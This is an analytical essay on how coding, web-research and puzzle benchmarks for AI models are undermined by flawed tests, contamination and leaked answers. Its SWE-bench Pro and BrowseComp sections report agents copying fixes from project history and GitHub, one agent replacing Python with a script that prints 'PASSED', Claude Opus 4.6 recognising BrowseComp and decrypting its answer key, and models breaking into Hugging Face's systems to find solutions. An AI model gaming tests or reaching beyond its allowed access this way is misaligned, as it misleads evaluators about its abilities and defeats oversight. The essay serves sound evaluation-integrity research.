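- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task ID from Django, which identifies the pull request but doesn't describe it. It gave a close version of the description and the exact change to the pattern that checks usernames, down to the line numbers.
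- GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence about database queries for users without a username. It named the right file and function and produced the condition that the fix had added. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but the model put the condition too early in the function. People who log in with an email address instead of a username could have been locked out.
- Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. The fix consisted of deleting these lines, so they also appear in the old code, which any model taking the test can read. This shows that Opus had memorized part of Astropy, but not necessarily that it knew the fix.

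OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve a problem if it had been in their training data, because training gave them details that the tests required but the problem description omitted. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model had memorized or how many points this added to the model's score.

Flawed tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two errors don't cancel out. Suppose two equally good models each solve 90% (about 376) of the 418 tasks without known flaws. One has memorized nothing from the benchmark and fails all 82 flawed tasks, so it scores 75.2%. The other has memorized enough to pass 31 of them, the number that GPT-5.2 passed, and scores 81.4%. The 6.2-point difference is about as large as the improvement in the best score over the preceding six months. That improvement may have been real, but the scores could not confirm it. OpenAI stopped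 reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### SWE-bench Pro and its three splits

Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k, released the harder SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified require changes to only one or two lines.

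The designers tried to prevent both problems that OpenAI later found in SWE-bench Verified. To keep the tests fair, they added a list of requirements to each description and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests would call. The pylint task would have been fair with such a list. When Deng and colleagues removed these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. The models therefore needed the added details for most of the tasks they had solved, and any omission from the list could make a task unfair.

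Against contamination, they divided the tasks into three splits.

| Split | Tasks | Source | What Scale publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Neither |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from startups | Scores only |

The open-source projects use copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to deter companies from training on the code, but the deterrent seems to have been weak. OpenAI's probing found some memorized tasks in the public split, though they were much rarer than in SWE-bench Verified and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. By April 2026, OpenAI was noting evidence of memorization alongside its own SWE-bench Pro score.

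The commercial split offers better protection against contamination because its code was never on the public internet. All models score lower on it. The first four rows below come from Scale's 2026 runs, which used a harness called mini-swe-agent, and their commercial scores are from Morph's page. The other rows are from the original paper.

| Model | Public | Commercial | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
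| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5, limited budget | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, limited budget | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, limited budget | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |

Morph's table puts Claude Sonnet 4 at 42.7% on the public split and 9.1% on the commercial one, but the public score comes from a run with a much larger budget. With the public score from the limited-budget run, which is probably the right comparison, the loss is 8.5 points rather than 34.

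The remaining differences could be due to memory of the public code or, as with the new ImageNet images, to harder tasks. Unequal drops between models are more informative. GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 on public code but fell behind it on private code, losing 10.9 points more. Chance may have exaggerated that gap, because its margin of error is about 10 points if the errors are independent, and these two models have the largest and smallest drops of the four.

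The held-out split could help separate the explanations. Its tasks come from the same kind of project as the public ones, but Scale never released them. A model that does better on the public tasks than on the held-out ones has probably benefited from the public tasks' release. The held-out projects' code is on the internet, though, so a model could still have memorized it. Comparing results on the held-out and commercial splits would give some idea of how much public code helps, though any difference in difficulty would also affect the comparison. Scale has kept the held-out split for its own analysis of overfitting, and Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* states that the public leaderboards will not include results from that split.

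### From 23.3% to 80.3%, and a second audit

According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the public split rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This overstates the improvement in the models. The 23.3% matches GPT-5's score at medium reasoning effort, with at most 50 steps and $2 per task. At high effort and with a larger budget, the same model scored 41.8%, a gain of 18.5 of the 57 points without a new model. The 80.3% is Claude Fable 5's score in Anthropic's own harness, according to a June 2026 ranking on the site Wombatech. The highest score on Scale's board is 61.5%, though Scale has not listed a result for Fable 5.

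OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro and published the results in July 2026. An automated filter used the instructions, tests and models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed twice. In one review, AI agents with access to each task's code ran tests and investigated failures several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated the true share at about 30% and retracted its recommendation five months after making it.

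OpenAI again found narrow and wide tests, which it called "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts". It also found prompts that pointed the model towards the wrong behavior, and tests with low coverage, which accept incomplete solutions. The engineers considered low coverage the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

Low test coverage raises scores, so tasks with that flaw can be set aside when estimating the highest possible honest score. The engineers found about 24.7% of the tasks broken in some other way, and the agents found 23.3%. If nobody could solve those tasks from the instructions, the maximum would be between 75% and 77%. Fable 5 scored 80.3%, so either it passed some of them or the reviewers were too strict.

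The software containers for SWE-bench Pro included each project's full history, so an agent could find the later fix and copy it instead of writing its own. Morph cites a report on mini-swe-agent in which Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 21 of 100 tasks. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because of such copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

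### Scale's repairs

Scale AI and Reflection AI, which develops its own models, released a corrected version of the public split in September 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours judging the problems flagged by two AI-assisted audits. The team repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642.

| Main defect | Repaired | Removed |
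|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Fault in the grading program or container | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Most of the 228 grading repairs were technical changes, such as running only the relevant tests instead of a project's whole test suite, so the two thirds of the original tasks that appear in this table were not all unusable. The defects most like those in OpenAI's audit are unstated requirements, contradictions and tests that check too little. Together they affected 190 tasks, or 26%, close to OpenAI's estimate.

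The team corrected instructions to fit the tests, never the reverse. It then gave each corrected instruction to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the solution, and counted the repair only if this engineer's program passed the hidden tests. This directly checks for narrow tests, because an engineer who doesn't know about `get_annotation` will fail the pylint task just as a model does.

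Dan and colleagues also made cheating harder by cutting off internet access. Before the change, one leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. It solved only 237 of those tasks when it could no longer reach the site, a loss of 114 tasks, or 15.6 points on the public split. The old harness also graded programs in the same container where the agent had worked, so an agent could replace Python with a script that printed "PASSED" and get full credit without editing the project's code. The new harness copies the agent's changes into a clean container before grading them.

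Scores are much higher on the repaired version. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly solved 64.6% of the original (about 472 tasks), and it solved 95.5% of the new one (about 613). Even if the model had failed all 89 of the removed tasks, removing them would have raised its score only to 73.5%. The other 22 points must come from the repairs and from differences in how OpenAI and Scale ran the model. In one repaired task, about listing the applications on a Mac, the test required the name "Sample" while the instructions led models to answer "Sample.app". No model had solved the task before, but all five systems the team compared on it succeeded once the instructions mentioned that the name should omit ".app".

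Claude Opus 5 now leads with 99.4%, or all but four tasks, so the benchmark is saturated for the strongest models. The repairs also don't address memorization. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the projects and their fixes are older than the models, which may have learned the solutions in training. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1% of the repaired tasks but scored only 38.8% on Real-SWE, a small test on private company code (Specific Labs, *Introducing Real-SWE*, 2026). With only ten tasks in that test, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from memorization and how much from harder tasks.

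### Who checks the benchmark

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would report how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the publisher did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. The publisher would also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

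For SWE-bench Verified, the second score would have shown readers that the two hypothetical models, with scores of 75.2% and 81.4%, were equally good, because both would have scored 90% on the tasks without known flaws. Outsiders can't calculate this score for real models, because OpenAI did not publish which tasks it judged to be flawed in either audit, although it had released all its reviewers' ratings in 2024. OpenAI's agents and Scale's audits each identified exactly 200 problem tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but without published labels, readers can't check how many of them are the same.

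An audit trail matters more when the auditor competes on the test, and OpenAI rejected both tests while a rival was leading. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score on SWE-bench Verified, 80.9%, and GPT-5.2 had 80.0%. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it led Anthropic 56.4% to 52%, according to the score collection AI Stats. By the time OpenAI withdrew that recommendation, Fable 5 had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 58.6%.

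This pattern is a reason to check the findings, but most of them are well supported. OpenAI published evidence against its own GPT-5.2, and anyone can open the pylint and SymPy tasks and confirm the flaws. Artificial Analysis had independently found copying in SWE-bench Pro, and Scale, which had an interest in defending its benchmark, confirmed that many tasks were defective. The exact percentages are less certain because they depend on reviewers' judgment. In Scale's review, the engineers rejected 45 of the problems that the audits had reported, most often claims that the instructions gave away the solution.

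An auditor can also introduce bias unintentionally. OpenAI chose tasks for its first audit by looking at o3's failures. In one of its audits, Scale looked for reasonable solutions by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 that the tests had rejected, and found 39 tasks that the other audit had missed. Both methods are good at finding tests that are unfair to the chosen models. If another developer's model tends to solve problems in a different but valid way, the tests that reject its solutions are more likely to remain.

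All of these checks required public tasks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, reran models on the public split with a uniform setup. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how CAIS reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 and fixed several faults in the testing software. Other users reported problems on Scale's GitHub page. One found a task whose instructions require an empty result while the test expects the value "1". Another found that the testing software could silently mark a solution wrong if its tests ran longer than 60 seconds.

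Nobody outside Scale can audit the commercial split. Its tasks were produced the same way as the public ones, so many probably have similar defects, which may account for some of the lower scores. Without releasing the code, Scale could still publish audit results, such as the number of tasks independent engineers solved from the instructions alone.

Ganhotra wants the same rule for internal tests that companies cite in announcements. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on a benchmark called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It did not disclose what the tasks were or how they had been checked, and it gave no scores for other companies' models.

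## BrowseComp: when the model can look up the test

Scale AI cut off internet access to make it harder for models to copy SWE-bench Pro solutions. Testers can't do this with a web-research agent, which needs the web to do its task and may find the test there. This problem has affected BrowseComp, a benchmark that OpenAI released in April 2025.

### Questions written backwards

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with short answers that should not change over time. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025), the question writers started from a fact and described it through several details that each fit many candidates. For example, a writer could start from an obscure novel and ask for a 1980s book set in a lighthouse, written by someone who trained as a chemist and translated by someone born in Lisbon. Checking a proposed novel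 takes minutes, but finding the right one may take hundreds of searches.

The question writers confirmed that GPT-4o, o1 and an early version of Deep Research, OpenAI's web-research agent, could not solve the questions. They also ran five Google searches per question to check that the answer was not on the first page of results. At launch, Deep Research solved about half of the benchmark.

OpenAI published the benchmark with encrypted answers and a canary string. Both measures make accidental training less likely, because a web crawler that collects the file gets unreadable text and developers can filter for the string. But outsiders need the answers to score their own models, so the public release also had to include the means to decrypt them. An agent that can search the web and run code can therefore try to decrypt them too, and the canary string has no effect on a search tool. Neither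 measure stops a researcher from quoting a question and its answer in a paper.

### How Claude Opus 4.6 reached the answers

In February 2026, Anthropic reported a BrowseComp score of 86.81% for Claude Opus 4.6 in a multi-agent setup, where one agent divides up the work and others search, read pages and run code. It corrected the score in March, after an improved detection system flagged 11 answers that the model had reached through benchmark material. Nine of these answers came from ordinary leaks in research papers, conference submissions and GitHub issues, according to Context Studios' *Claude Opus 4.6 Eval Integrity Crisis*.

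In the other two runs, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and recovered the answer key. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* summarises Anthropic's account. In one case, the agents processed about 30 million tokens and searched in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, the model began to suspect that such an extremely specific question came from a test. It considered several known benchmarks before it identified BrowseComp. It could then decrypt the answers because everything needed to do so was public. In one run the model confirmed the recovered answer with an ordinary search, and in the other it submitted the answer without this check. Anthropic knows of no earlier case in which a model identified an unnamed benchmark and then recovered its answers.

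The model tried the same strategy on 16 other questions and failed for technical reasons, such as access restrictions. In four cases, the model abandoned its research to look for the benchmark and never gave a usable answer. The strategy produced two answers but may have prevented as many as four, so it may have lowered the overall score.

Anthropic does not classify this as an alignment failure, because nobody had told the model to avoid the benchmark. But the model had already concluded that it was probably taking a test when it went looking for the answers, so it had good reason to think the testers would not count this as research. Anthropic acknowledges that the runs raise concerns about how far a model may go to complete a long and difficult task.

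### A correction of three questions

| Setup | Original score | Corrected score | Answers flagged | Treatment of flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent | 86.81% | 86.57% | 11 | Ran again with the leaks blocked, 8 correct |
| Single agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 | Marked wrong |

Both scores fell by three questions, or 0.24 points, but Anthropic used different rules to correct them. If it had marked all 11 affected multi-agent answers wrong, the multi-agent score would have fallen to 85.94%. That would probably have been too harsh, since the model could solve most of these questions without the leaks it had found. But the corrected score may be slightly too high, because the model got a second attempt at these questions and other leaks may have remained online.

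The correction hardly changes the estimate of Opus 4.6's ability. A score near 87% on 1,266 questions has a standard error of about one point, and the choice of setup affects scores more than the leaks did. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a leaderboard that collects developers' reported results, lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 78.4% as a group of agents and 74.9% as a single agent.

Yet companies and journalists often rank models by differences this small. The same leaderboard listed GPT-5.5 at 84.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 84.3%, about one question apart. Later in 2026, Steel.dev listed Kimi K3 at 91.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%, a gap of five questions. Sampling error alone makes such rankings unreliable, and a few leaked answers can reverse them.

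The more serious concern is that the effect could grow well beyond the two affected runs. A model that recovers the key has the answers to all 1,266 questions, including the 170 that Opus 4.6 still got wrong after the correction. If a future model looked for the key whenever its research failed, and usually found it, it could score close to 100% without being any better at research.

More searching may also increase the risk. Anthropic flagged 0.87% of the multi-agent runs and 0.24% of the single-agent runs. The difference could be due to chance, since there were only 11 and 3 cases, but a group of agents that reads more pages has more opportunities to find a leak. Newer models may also be more likely to treat a question as a possible test. The Information reports that references to being tested appeared more often in output from Anthropic's Mythos model than in output from its predecessors.

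Each test run can leave more traces of a benchmark online. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* discusses Anthropic's finding that some commercial websites automatically turn search queries into permanent public pages. If an agent includes part of its reasoning in a query on such a site, later agents may find it.

### Other tests with web access

Seven months before Anthropic's correction, *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) measured a simpler form of the problem. The paper defines search-time contamination as retrieving clues to an answer from material derived from the test itself. The researchers, at Scale AI, ran three research agents from the search company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They counted a run as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face.

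| Agent | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36% | 1.20% | 2.34% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44% | 1.11% | 1.90% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36% | 0.99% | 4.15% |

The paper's headline figure of about 3% fits Humanity's Last Exam but is too high for SimpleQA. In some transcripts, the agent acknowledged finding the official answer and gave it instead of its own.

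Agents were often more accurate on contaminated questions, but those questions may have been easier. To check, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran them. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If this means percentage points, the effect on the whole of Humanity's Last Exam was about half a point, which is small compared with the benefit of search. Search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on that exam.

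Hugging Face was probably not the only source of leaks. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell when Han and colleagues restricted searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. Later pages therefore helped, though some may have contained legitimate information. The date filter could also miss pages without a recorded date.

The benchmarks' protections had not prevented the leaks. Users must request access to the official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA on Hugging Face, but other users had uploaded open copies, some with the canary string removed.

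The leak rate also depends on the agent's tools. Han and colleagues found that agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages, possibly because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. A low rate in 2025 therefore might not hold for later agents with better tools.

### When finding a leak changes the answer

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort the pages that agents retrieve into those that only identify a benchmark, those that contain the question or its source, and those that contain both the question and the answer. They ran an open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six sets of medical questions with and without web search. The answer shares below are calculated from their counts.

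| Test | Questions | Agent retrieved the answer | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

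On MedXpertQA, search raised the score by 12 points although the agent retrieved fewer than 1% of the answers. Nearly all of the gain must therefore have come from something else, presumably useful medical information. MedMCQA is different because exam-preparation websites have widely copied its questions. The agent got 95% of the questions right when it had retrieved the answer, and 84% when it had found only pages that identified the benchmark. If it would have got 84% of the leaked questions right without the leaks, they added about 2.5 points to its score.

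Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4% on Humanity's Last Exam, which matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 with no sign of a leak (20.8%). But the agent retrieved the answers to only three questions, so leaked answers can account for at most 2 points. The 77 questions may simply have been harder than the rest.

A high leak rate does not necessarily mean a large gain in score either. On 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer 60 times. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it could already answer most of the questions whose answers it found.

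### Blocklists and transcript review

A blocklist prevents an agent from opening web addresses known to contain test material. Anthropic published the one it used for Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 27 text patterns and blocks any address that contains one of them. Some patterns cover entire websites, including Hugging Face and several homework-help sites, which also blocks legitimate sources. Others cover a single post on X or Medium, which suggests that Anthropic added sources as it discovered them. If so, the list will always miss leaks that nobody has noticed yet.

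A filter has to cover all of the agent's tools. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) released safeguards that check search queries, search results and page requests for benchmark names and known sources. They also argue for running the agent's code in isolation, because otherwise the agent may reach the answers without using the filtered tools.

Using a different search engine may only change which tests leak. The agent Valyu appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. Wang and colleagues found that it had no leaks on the 100 MedQA questions but a 78% leak rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

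Transcript review can catch leaks that a blocklist misses. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript and flag possible leaks. Staff then checked the flagged cases and scored the confirmed ones as incorrect. An improved version of the review later found three more cases, so Anthropic lowered the published score from 53.1% to 53.0% on February 17, 2026.

The number of leaks found depends on the detection rule. Pang and colleagues, who audited leading open agents on BrowseComp and similar tests, counted a leak only if a text pattern flagged a suspicious request and a model then confirmed that the retrieved page closely matched the question. This avoids false alarms from pages that merely mention a benchmark, but a blog post that repeats a question without naming the benchmark could be missed by the first check. Wang and colleagues instead had a model look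 for answers in the retrieved text. On Medbullets, where people had labelled the leaks, everything the model flagged was a real leak, but it missed about one in six of the labelled leaks.

Developers of coding agents now use similar reviews. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes ways to obtain reference solutions in all four of its agent benchmarks, from the project history or through web search. Laguna's developers removed the solutions from the project history and reviewed every run with a model and by hand. They found no significant cheating.

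Outsiders usually can't repeat such a review, because commercial research agents show only a summary and a list of sources. Wang and colleagues want developers to release the queries and intermediate evidence as well. But publishing complete transcripts can put questions and answers back on the web, where later agents may find them. Developers could avoid this by giving auditors private access to the transcripts.

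### Offline copies of the web

A tester can also replace the live web with a fixed collection of documents. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built such a collection for 830 of BrowseComp's questions. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find pages supporting each clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and searching for missing pages. To make the search harder, the team added pages that looked relevant but did not support the answer. The final collection has 100,195 documents.

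Because every agent searches the same documents, researchers can change the model and the search tool separately. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a keyword search tool and 70.1% with one that matches text by meaning. For Claude Opus 4, the same change raised the score from 15.5% to 36.1%. When agents use different search engines on the live web, a reader might attribute such a difference to the models instead of the search engines that caused it.

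The fixed collection also has drawbacks. Chen and colleagues had to drop 436 questions, mostly because they could not collect or verify complete evidence, and those questions may be harder than average. An agent also has far fewer irrelevant pages to search than on the real web. The search tool returned only the first 512 tokens of each document, which left out the answer for 13.5% of the questions.

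A larger document collection makes the search more realistic but may support fewer questions. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on a version of BrowseComp-Plus that uses 553 million web documents, which other researchers had collected independently of the benchmark. That version has only 57 questions. At a score of 70%, each model's standard error is about 6 points, so two models would need to differ by about 17 points for the gap to equal two standard errors of the difference.

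A test that doesn't require browsing can be run without internet access, provided the isolation holds. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing to look for benchmark solutions.

### Answers the model already knows

A model can still remember a test after it is removed from the web. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models on BrowseComp without tools and counted a question as solved if at least one of four attempts was correct. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions this way. It may have seen some answers in training and guessed others from general knowledge.

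The researchers then gave the models the BrowseComp-Plus search tool but removed all documents that supported the answers. M2.5's score fell to 8.0%, far below its score without search. The transcripts suggest that this happened because the models tended to abandon even correct guesses when search didn't confirm them. More than half of their queries came from their own guesses instead of from something they had read, so they were often using search to confirm a guess.

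To test search without this help from memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. No model solved more than 2% without tools. With search, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and their ranking changed. People needed about as much effort on both tests, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the drop.

Pang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their 9-billion-parameter agent scored 61.6% on BrowseComp and 31.3% on LiveBrowseComp. Because their safeguards applied to both tests, finding BrowseComp's answers online probably doesn't explain much of the 30-point gap.

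Recent questions offer only temporary protection because later models will train on the same news and records, so testers will need to keep writing new ones. They will also need to block the copy of LiveBrowseComp on Hugging Face.

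## ARC-AGI: public tasks with hidden tests

BrowseComp published all its questions and encrypted the answers. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019, publishes some tasks and keeps others hidden. Its organizer, the non-profit ARC Prize, uses the hidden tasks to check results on the public ones.

In ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule is different in each task, and might be to recolor the largest shape or to complete a pattern behind an obstacle. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover the goal and reach it, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with how many a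 person new to the game needs.

### Who can run what

| Set | Who runs systems on it | What it protects against | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training and evaluation tasks | Anyone | Nothing | Developers can train on the answers or tune to the tasks |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize, on commercial models and selected open submissions | Training on published answers | The tasks pass through other companies' servers |
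| Private | The competition platform Kaggle, on entrants' code, offline | Leaks through those servers | Entrants could tune to the scores they get back |

ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation, semi-private and private sets each have 120 tasks. According to eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*, the organizers calibrated the three sets so that scores on them are directly comparable.

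ARC Prize has to send its tasks to commercial models, so it requires their providers to agree to retain no data. It leaves web search off because a search query could carry a task onto the web. It also tests commercial models only from companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, reasoning that a company with many customers needs a model that is good at more than the test. These measures depend partly on trust. ARC Prize acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time, which is why it calls the set semi-private, and it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

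The private set requires less trust in entrants and model providers because neither sees the tasks. Entrants upload programs to Kaggle, which runs them without internet access. The ban on internet access also excludes models such as GPT and Claude, which entrants can use only online, so the strongest commercial models have no private-set scores.

Even when tasks are hidden, a team's best score can be partly luck if the team sees its scores and can try again. In 2026, 8,466 teams made 98,208 submissions to the two Kaggle competitions, or about 12 each. If a team submits 12 programs that would each solve 24% of all possible tasks, and their errors are independent, the best score on 120 tasks will be about 6 percentage points too high on average. To address this in the 2025 competition, ARC Prize used the semi-private tasks for the live ranking and scored the final programs once on the private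 tasks.

For open submissions, ARC Prize also compares the public and semi-private scores. It accepts a result if they are within 10 points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 points on ARC-AGI-3. The range for ARC-AGI-2 looks too narrow. If a program would solve half of all possible tasks, and both sets were random samples of 120, the difference between its scores would have a standard error of

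√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 120) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 points.

An honest program would then fall outside the 3-point range more than half the time. Matching the sets for difficulty reduces this variation, but probably not enough.

The range for ARC-AGI-3 has the opposite problem when scores are low. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones in July 2026. The public score was about 1.7 times as high, even though ARC Prize considers the public games harder. The gap was only 5.55 points, so it would easily pass the 15-point check.

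### Results in late 2026

The ARC-AGI-2 competition ended in December 2026 with a winning score of 91.25% on the private set, up from 24% a year earlier. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, competed under the name Fields Model and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Contamination is very unlikely to explain the increase because the programs ran offline on tasks the entrants had never seen. Selection can't account for a 67-point increase either. ARC-AGI-2 will not return as an official Kaggle competition, and ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

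On ARC-AGI-3, the best verified score of a commercial model on the semi-private games rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July and 62.7% in September. By December the leader in the standard harness was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 81.2%. Several models score much higher in a second harness, called the provider adapter:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
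| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance to the lack of these two features.

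The harness can also change conclusions about reasoning effort. In the standard harness, ARC Prize measured GPT-6 Astra at 38.6% with medium effort and 62.7% with maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every level from medium to maximum. The extra effort had apparently been compensating for lost memory. Hiding the games doesn't settle which harness gives the fairer comparison.

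High scores on the public games are weaker evidence. Zeng and colleagues report 99% with their own harness, in which models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happens in the game. They could study these games while developing the harness. They also used a second model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which can raise a score but not lower it. ARC Prize has not verified the 99% score.

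### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a lab in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM. They reported that the model, with only 27 million parameters, solved 41% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks after training on about 1,000 tasks. They credited its brain-inspired architecture, in which a slow module plans and a fast module works out the details. The two modules take turns updating a shared memory, and then the model predicts the output grid. An outer loop feeds the result back in to be refined again until the model halts itself or reaches a limit.

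After the claim spread widely, ARC Prize checked both the score and the explanation. Its *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM solved 32% of 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The 9-point drop on ARC-AGI-1 is weak evidence of overfitting, because it is only about 1.7 standard errors and the public tasks are somewhat easier. ARC Prize had expected an overfitted model to fall to about 10% or less, and it called 32% impressive for such a small model.

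The hidden test supported the score but couldn't show what had produced it. To find that out, ARC Prize needed Sapient's public code, which it changed one part at a time and reran on the public evaluation tasks.

| Change to HRM | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters in place of the two modules | About 5 points lower |
| The same swap, with no refinement | About equal |
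| Training with no refinement, compared with one round of it | 13 points lower |
| Training with one pass through the loop, compared with eight | Half the score |
| Training on the 400 evaluation tasks only, without 560 others | 31% instead of 41% |
| 300 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Nearly the same |

In the ablations, the hierarchical architecture therefore added at most about 5 points. The real gain may be smaller, because nobody tuned the transformer's settings and HRM used more computation for the same number of parameters. Changing how many steps the two modules take in each round also lowered the score, so Sapient had chosen good settings for its design, although the design itself made little difference.

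The refinement loop mattered much more. It could reasonably count as architecture too, since it is part of the model's computation, but it doesn't depend on the two modules. It worked with the ordinary transformer, and the earlier Universal Transformer had a similar loop. Much of the loop's benefit came during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but run with only one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with a single pass.

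HRM's training data explains much of the rest. Sapient trained it on the example pairs from the evaluation tasks themselves, including altered copies with rotated grids or swapped colors. This isn't contamination, because Sapient didn't train on the answers to the test grids and ARC-AGI gives every solver the example pairs. But when HRM answers, it gets only the new grid and an ID number for the task, not the example pairs, so it must have learned during training which rule belongs to that ID. The trained network can't attempt a task whose ID it hasn't trained on.

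ARC Prize's hidden test therefore had to include training on the examples of the hidden tasks, in the same nine-hour run that produced the answers. The tasks were new and the 32% score was correct, but it measures this whole procedure rather than how well a finished model reasons about unfamiliar puzzles.

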